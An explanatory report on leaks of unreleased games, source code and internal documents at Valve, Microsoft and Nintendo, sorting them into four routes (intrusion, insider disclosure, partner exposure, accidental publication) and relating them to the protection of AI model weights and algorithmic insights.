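# Leaks of unreleased software, games and internal documents, and what they teach about protecting AI models

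## What companies try to keep secret and how it gets out

A software leak happens when a company's private material reaches people the company never allowed to have it. The material may appear on a public website, or it may reach only a rival firm, a foreign intelligence service or one teenager's hard disk. Game studios, operating system makers and, more recently, AI model developers have all had unreleased products and internal documents leak, often despite strict secrecy rules.

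Companies have different reasons for secrecy. A game studio wants to control what the public sees first, and fears that players will judge a game by an unfinished version with missing art. A maker of operating systems worries that attackers will search its code for weaknesses. An AI developer may have spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a set of files that a thief with enough computers could use almost immediately.

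### The secrets and the people who need them

A build is a runnable version of a program at one point in its development. A build of a game a year before release might have grey boxes in place of buildings and a hidden menu that lets testers skip any fight. Programmers make builds constantly to check that their changes work together. Testers, who often work for outside firms, need them to find faults. Console makers such as Sony and Nintendo receive nearly finished builds because they must approve each game before it can run on their machines. Anyone with a build and the right hardware can run it, but cannot easily see how it works inside.

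That requires the source code, the human-readable text from which programmers make the build. One line of a game's source code might set how much health a player loses in a fall. Anyone with the code can change the program, search it for security holes and, if the copy is complete enough, make new builds. Programmers need access to the parts they work on, and so do some outsiders, such as a hardware maker whose device has to work with another company's operating system.

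Programmers keep source code in a repository, which stores the current text and the history of changes to it. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* describes Google's, which in January 2015 held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files. More than 25,000 developers shared it, and all of them could see most of the code. Google restricted access to some configuration files and to algorithms critical to its business. It also logged every read, so if someone added a sensitive file by mistake, administrators could delete it and check who had opened it. Google kept most of the code open so that teams could reuse each other's work and a single developer could change thousands of files across the company in one step, but this openness also means that one stolen login may expose a great deal of code.

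Internal documents are the other things a company writes for itself, such as design plans, release schedules, contracts, slides and chat messages. Access to them tends to be wide and poorly tracked, since lawyers, accountants and advertising agencies all need some of them. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group of hackers, some of them juveniles, carried out attacks in 2021 and 2022 that the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US government panel, later investigated. Tech Newsday's *Ditch SMS-based MFA, urges board investigating Lapsus$ gang’s successful attacks* reports that one games company the group attacked lost the source code of two flagship titles and material from its Confluence and Slack servers (an internal wiki and a chat service).

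AI developers also have to protect their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that, with a small amount of code, make up a working model. In its study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites an estimate that those of OpenAI's GPT-4 take up terabytes. According to the study, a thief would want the weights because they make it possible to run a model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less for every 750 words or so.

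The engineers who train a model and keep it running handle its weights, but RAND points out that most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file. A developer can therefore give staff and customers an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. Cloud hosts are the main outsiders who hold copies. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, describes the arrangement on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into an account that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. This keeps customers' questions from the developer, but it also means the developer relies on AWS's security.

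Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, are harder to pin down because they sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the transformer's attention mechanism as an example of an insight small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Google's researchers published that idea openly, but it shows how little information a damaging leak may need to contain. Researchers need such insights to do their work, as do many of the engineers who implement them, and each additional person who knows one adds to the risk of a leak.

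### Four routes

The material gets out in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them.

- Intrusion: an outsider enters the company's own systems without permission, for example by logging in with an employee's stolen password.
- Insider disclosure: someone to whom the company gave access, such as an employee, passes the material on. Money, a grievance or the wish to impress a friend may be behind it.
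- Partner exposure: the leak runs through a contractor, supplier, licensee or customer that held a copy or had access.
- Accidental publication: the company itself puts the material where outsiders can read it. In 1996 a games magazine came with a demo disc for the football game *Actua Soccer*, and the disc turned out to contain the game's source code.

Security researchers sort incidents in a similar but not identical way. The telecoms company Verizon maintains a widely used scheme for recording incidents, and its *VERIS Actors* divides the people responsible into external, internal and partner. It has no separate category for accidents because the scheme records what people did separately from who they were, listing error as a type of action alongside hacking and misuse.

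The two systems treat contractors and partners differently. Verizon counts an independent contractor as internal staff, and does not hold a partner responsible when an attacker merely uses that partner as a way in. The four routes classify a leak by where the secret escaped, regardless of who was to blame. If a thief breaks into a testing firm and copies a studio's game from the testing firm's computers, that is partner exposure, even if the firm did nothing wrong. This seems the more useful way to sort leaks when deciding where to add protection.

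None of the routes requires great skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an attacker might obtain algorithmic insights and asked experts to rate how feasible each was. The experts rated exploiting exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. Those three methods correspond fairly closely to intrusion, accidental publication and insider disclosure. The ratings are based on expert judgement rather than a count of real incidents.

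Actual attacks often fit more than one category. Tech Newsday reports that in January 2022, Lapsus$ reached a service provider's internal tools by taking over the computer of a customer-support contractor, who worked for an outsourcing firm the provider had hired. That attack was both an intrusion and a partner exposure. The group also paid insiders. According to Workplace Privacy Report, a law-firm blog, the review board found that Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week to employees, who might hand over a password or approve the attacker's login request in return. When an employee sells a login and an outsider uses it, the attack is part insider disclosure and part intrusion, and a company that guards against only one has addressed only part of the attack.

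### Taking a copy and publishing it

People tend to use the word "leak" for the moment when files appear online. Someone may have taken them years earlier, and many stolen copies never appear online.

Attackers quietly stole source code from Microsoft in the winter of 2020–21, as part of a campaign that Microsoft called Solorigate. They had hidden malicious code in network-management software from the firm SolarWinds. Microsoft (2020) blamed a "very sophisticated nation-state actor" and reported that the intruders had used one account to view source code in a number of repositories but could not change any. In February, Microsoft (2021) added that they had also downloaded parts of the code for the cloud platform Azure, the device-management service Intune and the mail server Exchange. Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys left in the code, but Microsoft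 found no working ones there. Neither announcement mentions any publication of the code. A spy has little to gain from publishing stolen code, since doing so would show the victim what to repair.

Microsoft was not very worried about this. Its source code is already viewable inside the company, and it says it plans its defences on the assumption that attackers know the code. That is a reasonable approach to keeping its customers safe, but it helps less when a secret is valuable because others lack it, as with a studio's unannounced game or an AI developer's unreleased weights.

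Some stolen copies surface only years later. Symantec confirmed in January 2012 that hackers had taken the source code of its remote-access program pcAnywhere in 2006. In 2020 a ransomware group (criminals who steal or lock up data and demand payment) put the source code of the shooter *Crysis 3* online behind a password, and hardly anyone noticed until the password came out in 2024.

A company can also expose files without having them stolen, for example by leaving a folder open to the internet for a week and closing it before any stranger looks inside. To tell whether anyone did look, the company needs a record of who read what, as Google kept for its repository.

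### The usual controls

Most companies start by limiting who knows a secret. A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee or partner promises not to disclose what they learn. It gives the company grounds to dismiss or sue them, but it cannot stop anyone from copying a file. Compartmentalisation goes further by giving each person access only to what their work needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, because it reduces the number of places where a secret is stored and the number of people who know all of it. They concede that strict versions slow work down, and compartmentalisation is also hard to combine with the open repositories described above.

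Companies also put up barriers to intruders. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. Its quality varies a lot, and according to Tech Newsday, the review board criticised organisations for ignoring the risks of codes sent by text message or voice call. It also does little against a bribed employee who approves the attacker's request. Network segmentation divides a company's systems into zones with checks between them, so that someone who breaks into the mail server cannot go straight from there to the source code.

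Monitoring of outgoing data means watching for unusual transfers, such as a tester's account copying an entire repository at three in the morning. It works best for large assets. RAND, which grades the protection of model weights on a five-level security scale, considers the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Monitoring cannot detect a secret short enough for a researcher to remember. A watermark is a hidden mark that shows which copy, and so which recipient, a leak came from. For example, a studio might give each tester a build with a slightly different pattern in the background of the screen. Watermarks do not prevent copying, but they may deter people who know about them.

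After a leak, the owner can send takedown notices and the police can pursue the thief. A takedown notice demands that a website remove the material, usually on copyright grounds. This can slow the spread of a leak but does not reach copies that people have already saved. Prosecution punishes the thief and may deter others, if the police can find a suspect within reach of a court. *Lapsus$ Report Reveals Law Enforcement Struggles Against Cyber Threats* (Morales, 2023) reported the board's view that law enforcement was ill-prepared for groups like Lapsus$.

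Watermarks and takedown notices work only once a copy turns up somewhere, so they do nothing against a thief who keeps the files to himself.

### The choice of cases

The cases below run from 2003 to 2026 and fall into eight groups, three of which concern AI developers. This report includes them because they are well documented (in court files, company statements and careful reporting) and because together they cover all four routes and every kind of asset described above, from a half-finished game to the weights of a language model.

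Well-known leaks are unrepresentative, because a leak generally becomes well known when someone talks about it, such as a hacker who boasts, a journalist who has the documents or a prosecutor who files charges. Lapsus$ is an extreme example. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the group drew attention almost at once because it was so open about how it picked targets and organised its attacks. A state agency that copies the same files says nothing, and the victim may never find out or may choose not to disclose the theft. This skews any count based only on published leaks.

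So the cases can show how each route works and what harm it did, but not how common it is. The nearest thing to a measure of frequency is Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, and 48% of them involved third parties, according to eSecurity Planet's summary, *2026 Verizon DBIR*. That is a reason to take partner exposure seriously, but the study counts data breaches of every kind, and there is no particular reason to expect the same share among thefts of unreleased games or model weights.

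## Valve: the theft of Half-Life 2 in 2003 and later leaks

Valve, a games company in Bellevue, Washington, makes the *Half-Life* series of science-fiction shooters and runs Steam, an online store where many other companies also sell their games. It has lost unreleased material several times since 2003. In the first case, a young German fan broke in and copied the source code of *Half-Life 2* while Valve was still working on the game. The largest loss, in August 2026, was an archive of about 12 terabytes that may simply have been stored on an open server.

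### The break-in

The fan was a programmer named Axel Gembe. Combine OverWiki's *Half-Life 2 leak*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, tells the story from his side but gives no footnotes for the details of the break-in. By its account, Gembe had the idea in 2002 of searching Valve's network for news of the sequel. He did not expect to get anywhere, but his first attempt succeeded. Valve had protected its network fairly well from the outside, but one server in its range of internet addresses had no firewall between it and Valve's internal systems. The server belonged to Tangis, a wearable-computing firm managed by the brother of Valve's co-founder Gabe Newell. Through it, Gembe found an account called "build" with a blank password, and he soon had access to everything.

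He began with design documents and notes about the game. As the weeks passed and nobody noticed him, he grew bolder and found the source code, which he downloaded on 19 September 2003. If he acted soon after having the idea, he had been inside Valve's network for most of a year by then.

The game would not run on his computer at first, so he changed the code until a basic version did. He had taken only the trunk, the main line of development. Valve's programmers also kept many branches, side copies for working on one part of a game without disturbing the rest, but there were too many for him to check.

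Gembe then shared the code with someone he trusted. He later told the games site Eurogamer that some bragging was involved, but that the other person "assured me he would keep it to himself" (GamesBeat, *The GTA VI leak is the latest of many in gaming history*). The source code appeared online on Thursday 2 October. It was of little use to players, according to CRN's *Stolen Video Game Source Code Circulating*, but a playable version followed early the next Tuesday. Maps from various stages of the game's production also leaked.

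### Two accounts of how he got in

Newell confirmed the leak on a fan site, in a post that Gibson reproduced in *Half-Life 2 Source Leak*. By comparing the mail server's traffic with Newell's travel schedule, Valve worked out that someone had started reading his email around 11 September. Soon afterwards his computer began to malfunction. He could not find a virus, so he wiped the hard drive and reinstalled everything. Around 19 September someone copied the source code. Someone had also installed keystroke recorders on several of Valve's machines. Newell guessed that the recorders had arrived through a flaw in Microsoft Outlook.

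The two accounts agree on the date of the copying but differ on how the intruder got in. Gembe described using a neighbouring company's server and a blank password, while Newell pointed to a faulty email program. Newell called his explanation speculation, and it covered only the keystroke recorders, not the original entry. Some of this caution was lost as the story spread. CNN/Money (2003) linked the Outlook flaw to the break-in to Newell's email, though with a "possibly", and eWeek's *IE Gets Blame for Theft of Half Life 2 Code* reported that security experts blamed known, unpatched flaws in a different Microsoft program, the browser Internet Explorer.

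Gembe is probably the better witness on this point, since he knew what he had done and Newell was reasoning from traces a few weeks later. But Gembe had a reason to make the break-in sound like a lucky accident, and the wiki's version of his story leaves out the email reading and the keystroke recorders. He may have used both methods. There may also have been a second intruder, and Newell could not tell whether a year of attacks meant to knock Valve's servers offline was related to the theft.

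Newell noticed something was wrong several days before the code was stolen, but he treated it as a problem with one computer. Wiping his machine did not help, because Gembe already had access to the rest of the network. If Gembe's account is right, fixing Outlook on every computer in the building would not have closed his way in either.

### The job offer and the trial

Newell's post asked fans to help find the thieves and gave an email address for tips. According to PC Gamer's *The biggest leaks in PC gaming history*, Newell eventually obtained one hacker's contact information by pretending that he might hire him. The German authorities then made arrests, and one of the hackers received two years' probation after a trial. GamesBeat adds that Gembe eventually confessed.

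Combine OverWiki also reports that the police arrested Gembe, but says the charges were unrelated to the leak. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Gembe's friend had published the files, and a court could have tried Gembe for computer crimes without holding him responsible for the publication. Neither account lists the charges, so Gembe's sentence is weak evidence of how courts punish leaking itself.

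A job at Valve was good bait for someone whose favourite game was *Half-Life*. It would not have tempted a foreign intelligence service.

### Did the leak delay the game?

Valve had promised *Half-Life 2* for 30 September 2003 and released it on 16 November 2004. Later retellings often blame the theft for the whole gap. PC Gamer, for instance, gives the original date and then says the game came out 13 months later, after the hack.

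The claim came from Christophe Ramboz, president of international operations at the game's publisher, VU Games. He told a French newspaper that the thieves had taken a third of the source code and that this would delay the game by at least four months, to April 2004, according to GameSpot's *Half-Life 2 delayed until April 2004* (2003). *Half-Life 2 Delayed Till April 2004* (2003), a blog post quoting another news report, adds his explanation that Valve needed the time to rewrite parts of the game. That explanation is at least partly plausible, since a studio might well want to change code that strangers had read, if only to make cheating harder.

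But according to the same blog post, VU Games had already postponed the game in September, before any code was online, from 30 September to an unspecified date in the holiday season. Ramboz's four months therefore run from around December to April. The game took another seven months after that, which his explanation does not cover.

Press reports at the time cast doubt on Ramboz's statement too. CNN/Money pointed out that large independent studios such as Valve usually set their own release dates, and that Valve had not confirmed this one. Valve's marketing director told GameSpot only that the company was still assessing the effects of the attack. VU Games was having a difficult year, and a theft would have been easier to announce than another missed deadline. Jenkins (2003), in *Half-Life 2 Delayed Till April*, called the explanation a "not entirely convincing excuse".

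The stolen game itself is the best evidence of how close Half-Life 2 was to being finished. Gembe copied it eleven days before the promised release, when a finished game should have been on its way to the shops. The leaked version had very basic multiplayer support, graphics options that did nothing, a less efficient engine than the final game and an ammunition system that Valve later dropped. Gembe had only the trunk, and some of the leaked maps were old, so players probably saw a rougher game than the best version inside Valve. Still, it is hard to believe that the game would have been ready in September, and a Christmas release also looks optimistic.

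The theft probably delayed the game, perhaps by much of the four months that Ramboz claimed, but most of the 13-month delay looks like ordinary lateness for an ambitious game.

The leak does not seem to have hurt sales either. CRN quoted a market analyst, David Cole, who expected *Half-Life 2* to be the year's biggest seller and doubted that the hacked version would change that much. The game sold at least 12 million copies, according to GamesBeat. Nobody knows how many it would have sold without the leak, but an early look at an unfinished version did not put most buyers off.

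The leak probably distressed the people making the game, though that effect is hard to measure. Newell's post began, "Ever have one of those weeks?" PC Gamer compares a leak of this kind to waking up to find the whole world reading the first draft of your novel and pointing out its flaws.

### Development files, 2016 to 2023

Later leaks from Valve mostly involved games that had been on sale for years and still have eager fans. According to Combine OverWiki, files that Valve shared with outside developers through a repository in 2016 and 2017 included material from the making of *Half-Life 2*, *Portal* and the online shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Some of it reached a fan forum. According to the wiki, nobody can fully confirm that the files are genuine. If they are, this was partner exposure, and it may have resulted from the common mistake of sharing a large folder when only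 a few of its files are needed.

A much bigger leak followed in January 2023, when internal development files for nine Valve games appeared together. The files for the team shooter *Team Fortress 2* alone came to 61 gigabytes, according to PC Gamer's *Biggest leak in Valve's history includes pretty much everything from Half-Life 2*. They included an artist's internal pitch for a female version of each character class. Small pieces of the same files had been surfacing for years, so a few people had probably had private copies long before the leak.

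### The archive of August 2026

On 29 August 2026 someone posted an archive of 12 to 13 terabytes online, which fans soon named the "teraleak". It came from Steam2, the system that delivered games to Steam's customers from 2003 until Valve replaced it in early 2013. The archive included betas and playtesting builds that studios had uploaded to Steam2 along with their finished games, according to Gizmodo's *A massive Steam leak has unearthed thousands of lost game builds* (2026).

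Tom's Hardware's *Massive 12TB Steam leak reveals decades of unreleased games* describes some of the finds, including a complete early build of the zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead* from June 2008, with voice lines and map sections that Valve later cut or changed. Modders also assembled a playable version of *Portal 2* from July 2009, so unfinished that some scenes borrow objects from other Valve games. That build contained a weapon model thought to come from *Half-Life 2: Episode 3*, Valve's cancelled sequel. The article describes nothing else from *Episode 3*, although its headline mentions unseen builds of the game. International Business Times' *Massive 12 Terabyte Valve Leak Exposes a Decade of Unreleased Games* (2026) reported that no playable version of *Episode 3* had turned up.

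Much of the archive belongs to other companies. A group called Hidden Palace has listed downloadable builds, including prototypes of *Grand Theft Auto III*, *Crusader Kings II* and *Sonic the Hedgehog 4*, though some entries have been removed because the builds lack files they need to run.

Estimates of the number of games vary because people are counting different things. A widely shared catalogue lists 10,876 depots, which are packages of files that Steam assigns to games. Bauer, in *Steam-Leak ist viel größer als gedacht*, points out that one game can have many depots, such as those for different languages, expansions and betas, and puts the total at hundreds of games. A depot can also cover many games. Gizmodo found one with the names of 2,700 games in its title, apparently a collection of trailers. The archive does not appear to contain customers' personal data, according to GAMINGbible's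 *Steam suffers huge 12TB leak affecting hundreds of games* (2026).

Most reports say that nobody hacked Valve. Gabe Follower, a well-known collector of information about the company, said he had verified that all the files came from a publicly accessible address on the old system, and another Valve watcher wrote that the address had no password. Tom's Hardware presented this as fact, but Gizmodo could not confirm it and asked Valve for comment. A later overview, *Las revelaciones del Teraleak de Steam* (Laguna, 2026), blames the leak on Valve's carelessness but concedes that nobody knows how it happened. One theory it describes is that someone had archived the files privately before the 2013 changeover and a fault later made them public. Another is that someone collected them in secret over several years and has only now released them.

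Valve had not commented in any of these reports. It is fairly safe to assume the files are real, since people have run some of the builds and the archive stops where Steam2 did. The claim that the server was open is plausible, but it rests largely on the word of a few enthusiasts. If they are right, the leak was an accidental publication by Valve and, for the other studios, a partner exposure, because they had given their builds to a shop that left them where anyone could take them. The archive's size evidently did not prevent the copying. Strangers might also have been reading the files for years before August 2026, which only Valve's access records, if it kept any, could confirm or rule out.

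Two smaller leaks followed in September. Combine OverWiki reports that the source code of F-Stop, an abandoned idea for a *Portal* sequel, leaked on 25 September. A system for delivering games to players would not normally hold source code, so this probably came from somewhere else. Earlier in the month, a fault after Steam's weekly maintenance had let outside tracking sites read the achievement lists (the goals a game rewards players for reaching) of unreleased games. 24 Канал's *Новий витік у Steam розкрив 19 неанонсованих ігор* counted 19 unannounced titles among them, and some of the lists revealed parts of the plot. The studios' games could have been exposed this way without any mistake by the studios themselves.

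## Microsoft: Windows and Xbox leaks by all four routes

Microsoft has lost secrets by each of the four routes. In 2004 part of the Windows source code appeared online, apparently from a licensee's computer. Between 2011 and 2013 a group of young hackers copied the plans of an unreleased Xbox and arranged the theft of prototypes from a Microsoft building. In 2012 an employee passed unreleased Windows files to a blogger. The hacking group Lapsus$ took some of Microsoft's source code in 2022, and in 2023 Microsoft gave a court files that still contained its console plans. The weak point was different each time, so fixing one would have done little to prevent the next leak.

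### Windows code from a partner's computer, 2004

On 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code of Windows 2000 and the older Windows NT 4.0 were on the internet. Several hundred megabytes of it had appeared the day before, according to *The Windows source code leak* (2004), a notice from the antivirus company Kaspersky.

By Friday a technology news site had traced the code to Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner since 1994. Mainsoft had a licence to use some of the Windows source code for its product MainWin, which turned Windows applications into programs for Unix, a rival family of operating systems. Webster (2004) relayed the findings in *BetaNews*. The leak contained 30,915 files dated 25 July 2000. They were a subset of Windows that Mainsoft had licensed, and they had apparently come from a Linux computer that Mainsoft used for development.

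This is good evidence, but neither company confirmed that the code leaked from Mainsoft. The security expert Chris Wysopal told eWeek that the code looked stolen from Mainsoft's machine unless someone had gone to great lengths to frame the firm. He thought Mainsoft had probably left it on a badly secured computer. Mainsoft promised to cooperate with investigators but would not confirm any link, according to a report on the Information Security News mailing list. Microsoft (2004) named no culprit, but it ruled out a breach of its own network and a leak from either of the two official programmes through which it showed code to customers, partners and governments. The source could still have been a partner with an older arrangement, such as Mainsoft.

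The files were three and a half years old when they surfaced. Mainsoft may have kept an old copy, or someone may have taken the code in 2000 and held on to it.

Mainsoft's licence covered only part of Windows, which limited the damage. Directions on Microsoft (2004), an analysis firm's report, described the leak as a small portion of the full source code and repeated Microsoft's statement that nobody could build a running version of Windows from it. Microsoft called in the FBI and wrote to people who had downloaded the files. It also arranged for some file-sharing programs to show a legal warning to anyone who searched for the code. None of these reports identifies who took the code.

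### Xbox Underground, 2011 to 2013

By 2011 Microsoft was designing the console that it later named the Xbox One. Game studios needed the tools and specifications early, so Microsoft put them on its Game Developer Network Portal, which required registered developers to log in and kept the most sensitive files in separate areas. Microsoft had more control over this portal than over a copy on Mainsoft's computer. But hundreds of people outside the company needed access, and an intruder might get in with any of their passwords.

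A small group of enthusiasts who called themselves the Xbox Underground began using such passwords in January 2011. They spent hundreds of hours in the portal, copying source code, technical specifications and assembly instructions for the new console, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Statement of Facts*, filed in January 2015 in the case of one member, Nathan Leroux. In a recorded call in July 2012, another member, David Pokora, worried that using several accounts at once would alert Microsoft. He wanted the company to believe only one developer had been hacked, so the group could keep its access.

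The group had many accounts to choose from. Pokora had boasted of more than 16,000 developer logins, though he may have been exaggerating. A third member, Austin Alcala, later admitted in court that he had sent the others a file of about 11,266 logins from one victim, according to the US Department of Justice's *Fourth Member of International Computer Hacking Ring Pleads Guilty to Hacking* (2015).

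Connecticut Public (2014) reported that a prosecutor called them "extremely sophisticated hackers" after the first guilty pleas. Dissent (2015), in *Judge sentences foreign hacker for first time ever in US*, quoted a local newspaper as saying they had gained access "in a simple way", with employees' usernames and passwords. They also attacked the databases behind some companies' websites, which takes more skill. Still, the time they were willing to spend once inside seems to have mattered most.

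Leroux used the stolen specifications and parts from online shops to build a counterfeit of the unreleased console. The group meant to post it to a buyer in the Seychelles, but FBI agents intercepted it in August 2012. An Australian member known as SuperDaE sold another counterfeit on eBay for about $5,000, and Leroux spent some of the money on university fees. SuperDaE later claimed that the buyer was the FBI. He had also given the games site Kotaku many documents about the console before Microsoft announced it.

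According to the indictment, quoted by Kotaku (2014), the group turned to burglary around September 2013. Pokora and Alcala allegedly "brokered a physical theft" from a secure building at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Two other people allegedly used stolen access credentials to enter the building and took three unreleased versions of the Xbox One. All four defendants in the case pleaded guilty to a single charge of conspiracy, so no trial tested the details of the burglary.

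The group also stole from Microsoft's partners. It downloaded an early copy of *Gears of War 3* from Epic Games and took helicopter simulation software that Zombie Studios had written for the US Army. It also used valid logins to enter Valve's network and copy what was apparently a version of Activision's *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 3*. SuperDaE said he had phoned Epic while drunk to point out holes in its security. Epic confirmed it had worked with a hacker to improve its network and had sent him a signed poster.

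The burglary happened about a year after FBI agents intercepted the first counterfeit, so the seizure had not stopped the group. Border officers caught Pokora, a Canadian, trying to enter the United States in March 2014, and a judge later sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors believed his was the first US conviction of a hacker based abroad for stealing trade secrets from American businesses.

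The US Department of Justice's press release *Four Members of International Computer Hacking Ring Indicted for Stealing Gaming Technology* put the value of everything the group stole, plus the victims' costs in responding, at $100 million to $200 million. It does not explain the basis for that range. In the July 2012 call, the hackers had hoped to get up to $30,000 for a batch of stolen material. An unreleased console's specifications can be worth far more to their owner than to a thief who has to find a buyer on eBay.

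### An employee and a blogger, 2012

Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft employee, did not need anyone else's password to leak from the company. He had worked there for seven years, most recently in Lebanon and Russia, and was angry about a poor performance review. According to ITPro's *Windows 8 trade secrets leaker given three-month jail term*, he uploaded unreleased updates for a version of Windows 8 to his personal account on Microsoft's online storage service in the summer of 2012, before Windows 8 went on sale that October. He also uploaded a developer's kit for the Activation Server, part of the system that checks whether a copy of Windows is genuine. He then leaked material to a French blogger known for publishing pictures of unreleased Windows versions.

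Microsoft learned of the leak because the blogger showed some code to someone else, who contacted Steven Sinofsky, then the head of Windows, in September 2012, according to Business Insider's *Former Microsoft Windows Chief Could Be Huge Witness In Criminal Case*. The published accounts do not mention any alarm at Microsoft when the files left. Microsoft's investigators searched the blogger's account on Hotmail, the company's email service, and found a message from Kibkalo, as Fox Business' *Ex-Microsoft Employee Charged With Leaking Trade Secrets To Blogger* reported from court documents.

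The blogger had tried to hide his identity, even falsely claiming to be from Quebec, but he used an email service owned by Microsoft, whose secrets he was publishing. Most companies with a leak could not count on the person publishing it to use their own email service.

Microsoft did not take the case to the FBI until July 2013, almost a year after its own inquiry, according to Windows Central's *Ex-Microsoft employee busted by the feds for leaking Windows 8 to press*. Prosecutors filed their complaint the following March, as eWeek's *Microsoft Ex-Employee Arrested for Windows 8, Other Leaks* reported, and the public then learned about the Hotmail search. *Microsoft Caught Secret Leaker by Reading E-mails*, a summary of a New York Times article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the search legal but unusual, because Microsoft had read a customer's private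 messages without a court order. A civil liberties expert warned that it might deter people from using Microsoft's services. Microsoft acknowledged that the search was unusual, and it reworked its privacy policy that same month after the backlash, according to bit-tech's *Former Microsoft employee jailed for Windows 8 leak*.

Kibkalo pleaded guilty and received three months in prison, a sixth of Pokora's sentence. The term counted from his arrest in March, so he had already served most of it. He then faced deportation to Russia.

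According to the Associated Press (2014), the complaint alleged that the blogger had tried to use Kibkalo's access to Microsoft's corporate network to get into its servers. If he had succeeded, the leak would have involved an intrusion as well as an insider disclosure.

### Xbox plans among the court exhibits, 2023

The 2023 leak came from a court case and required no theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, was fighting Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard in court, and the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had to publish the trial exhibits without the companies' secrets. On 7 September she settled the last disputes over what to black out and told both sides to confer and give the court a link to the redacted files.

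According to a 19 September 2023 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Microsoft provided the link to the files on 14 September, and the court uploaded them to a public page. The two sides then told the court that the files still contained non-public information, and the court took them down. The decisions about what to hide had been in place for a week before Microsoft sent the link, and the mistake came afterwards, in preparing or checking a folder.

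The exhibits included a design for an Xbox Series X without a disc drive, unannounced games from Microsoft's studio Bethesda and executives' discussions about buying Nintendo, according to ProPakistani's *Microsoft is Behind Its Own Massive Document Leak* (2023). PC Gamer's *FTC says Microsoft leaked its own stuff* reported that journalists and members of the public had downloaded everything before the court removed it.

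The FTC could easily have been suspected of the leak, and its spokesman, Douglas Farrar, quickly told NBC News that "Microsoft was responsible for the error in uploading these documents to ..." (quoted in mxdwn Games, 2023). Farrar had an obvious interest in saying so, but the judge's order supports his account. It does not assign blame, but it records that Microsoft supplied the link. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s massive Xbox leak is an error for the ages*, also treated the leak as Microsoft's accident.

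Phil Spencer, the head of Xbox, played down the damage, writing that "so much has changed" and promising to share the real plans when Microsoft was ready. He may have been right about some of the older emails, but according to Daily Maverick, the documents also described plans from as recently as 2022 for a device that Microsoft intended to sell in 2024. Those plans would probably have been useful to a competitor even if some details had since changed.

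Judge Corley gave the parties until 22 September to send a corrected set. This time everyone whose information appeared in the exhibits, including companies outside the case, had to certify in writing that they had checked the files. This is a simple and sensible precaution for any release of sensitive documents, but it would not have stopped Kibkalo, who leaked deliberately.

### What people did with the leaked code

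The main fear in 2004 was that attackers would find flaws in the Windows code and use them to break into computers. Alan Paller, a security expert, told the Washington Post that a leak of any portion could "dramatically increase the probability" of unknown flaws coming to light (article reposted to a mailing list by Coker, 2004).

Some evidence for this soon appeared. On 16 February, four days after discovering the leak, Microsoft began investigating a reported way to attack Internet Explorer, which someone had allegedly found by studying the leaked code. Microsoft replied that it already knew about the flaw and had fixed it in the latest version of the browser. People with older versions were still exposed, and Microsoft urged them to upgrade. The leak therefore seems to have helped someone find a usable flaw, but Microsoft's statement does not describe any attack on a real victim.

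A larger Windows leak came in September 2020, when someone posted a 43-gigabyte collection to the message board 4chan. It contained source code for Windows XP, along with code for Windows NT 3.5 and the original Xbox that had appeared online that May, according to Windows Central's *Alleged Windows XP source code leaked, spread on 4chan*. Several experts judged the files authentic. The poster claimed to have spent two months compiling Microsoft code that others had already leaked, according to BleepingComputer (2020). Gizmodo noted claims that the collection had circulated in private groups for some time. Microsoft said only that it was investigating, so it is unclear by which route the XP code first leaked.

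This leak looked more dangerous in some ways than the one in 2004. The XP code worked, according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan* (2020), and millions of computers still ran the system. But XP was nearly twenty years old, and researchers and attackers had already had a long time to examine it without the source code. Press reports from the week of the leak warned of new attacks but documented none, and they came too early to show whether any followed. Later evidence might not show this either, because an attacker who finds a flaw by reading leaked code has no reason to admit it, and the resulting attack may look the same as one based on a flaw found by trial and error.

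In the clearest case of harm from stolen code, members of the Xbox Underground used the source code of Electronic Arts' football game *FIFA 2012* to write software that generated the game's virtual currency automatically. Leroux sold the coins in batches of a million or more and claimed to have made $15,000 in one week. He told an acquaintance that the company didn't know about it. The group had not published the code, so Electronic Arts had no public leak to warn it.

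## Nintendo and Game Freak: stolen archives and contractors

Nintendo, the Japanese company behind *Super Mario* and several generations of games consoles, is known for being secretive about how it makes its games. From 2018 onwards, strangers posted many of its working files online, some about thirty years old. In 2024 a similar leak hit Game Freak, the Tokyo studio that develops the *Pokémon* games. Both leaks included files of mainly historical interest and much more recent work.

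### Why old files are worth stealing

Source code stays useful to its owner for decades, because a studio that wants to reissue a game on a new console can adapt the old code instead of starting again. Several studios have thrown theirs away and regretted it. VGDensetsu's essay on the Nintendo leaks, *Gigaleak, preservation, emulation and content distribution*, describes how Square Enix lost files from the first *Kingdom Hearts*. The developers of a later edition had to take apart a retail copy of the game and recreate much of the artwork. Nintendo was more careful and even kept code belonging to other companies. Square Enix recovered the source code for its *Mana* games from Nintendo's archive when it wanted to reissue them.

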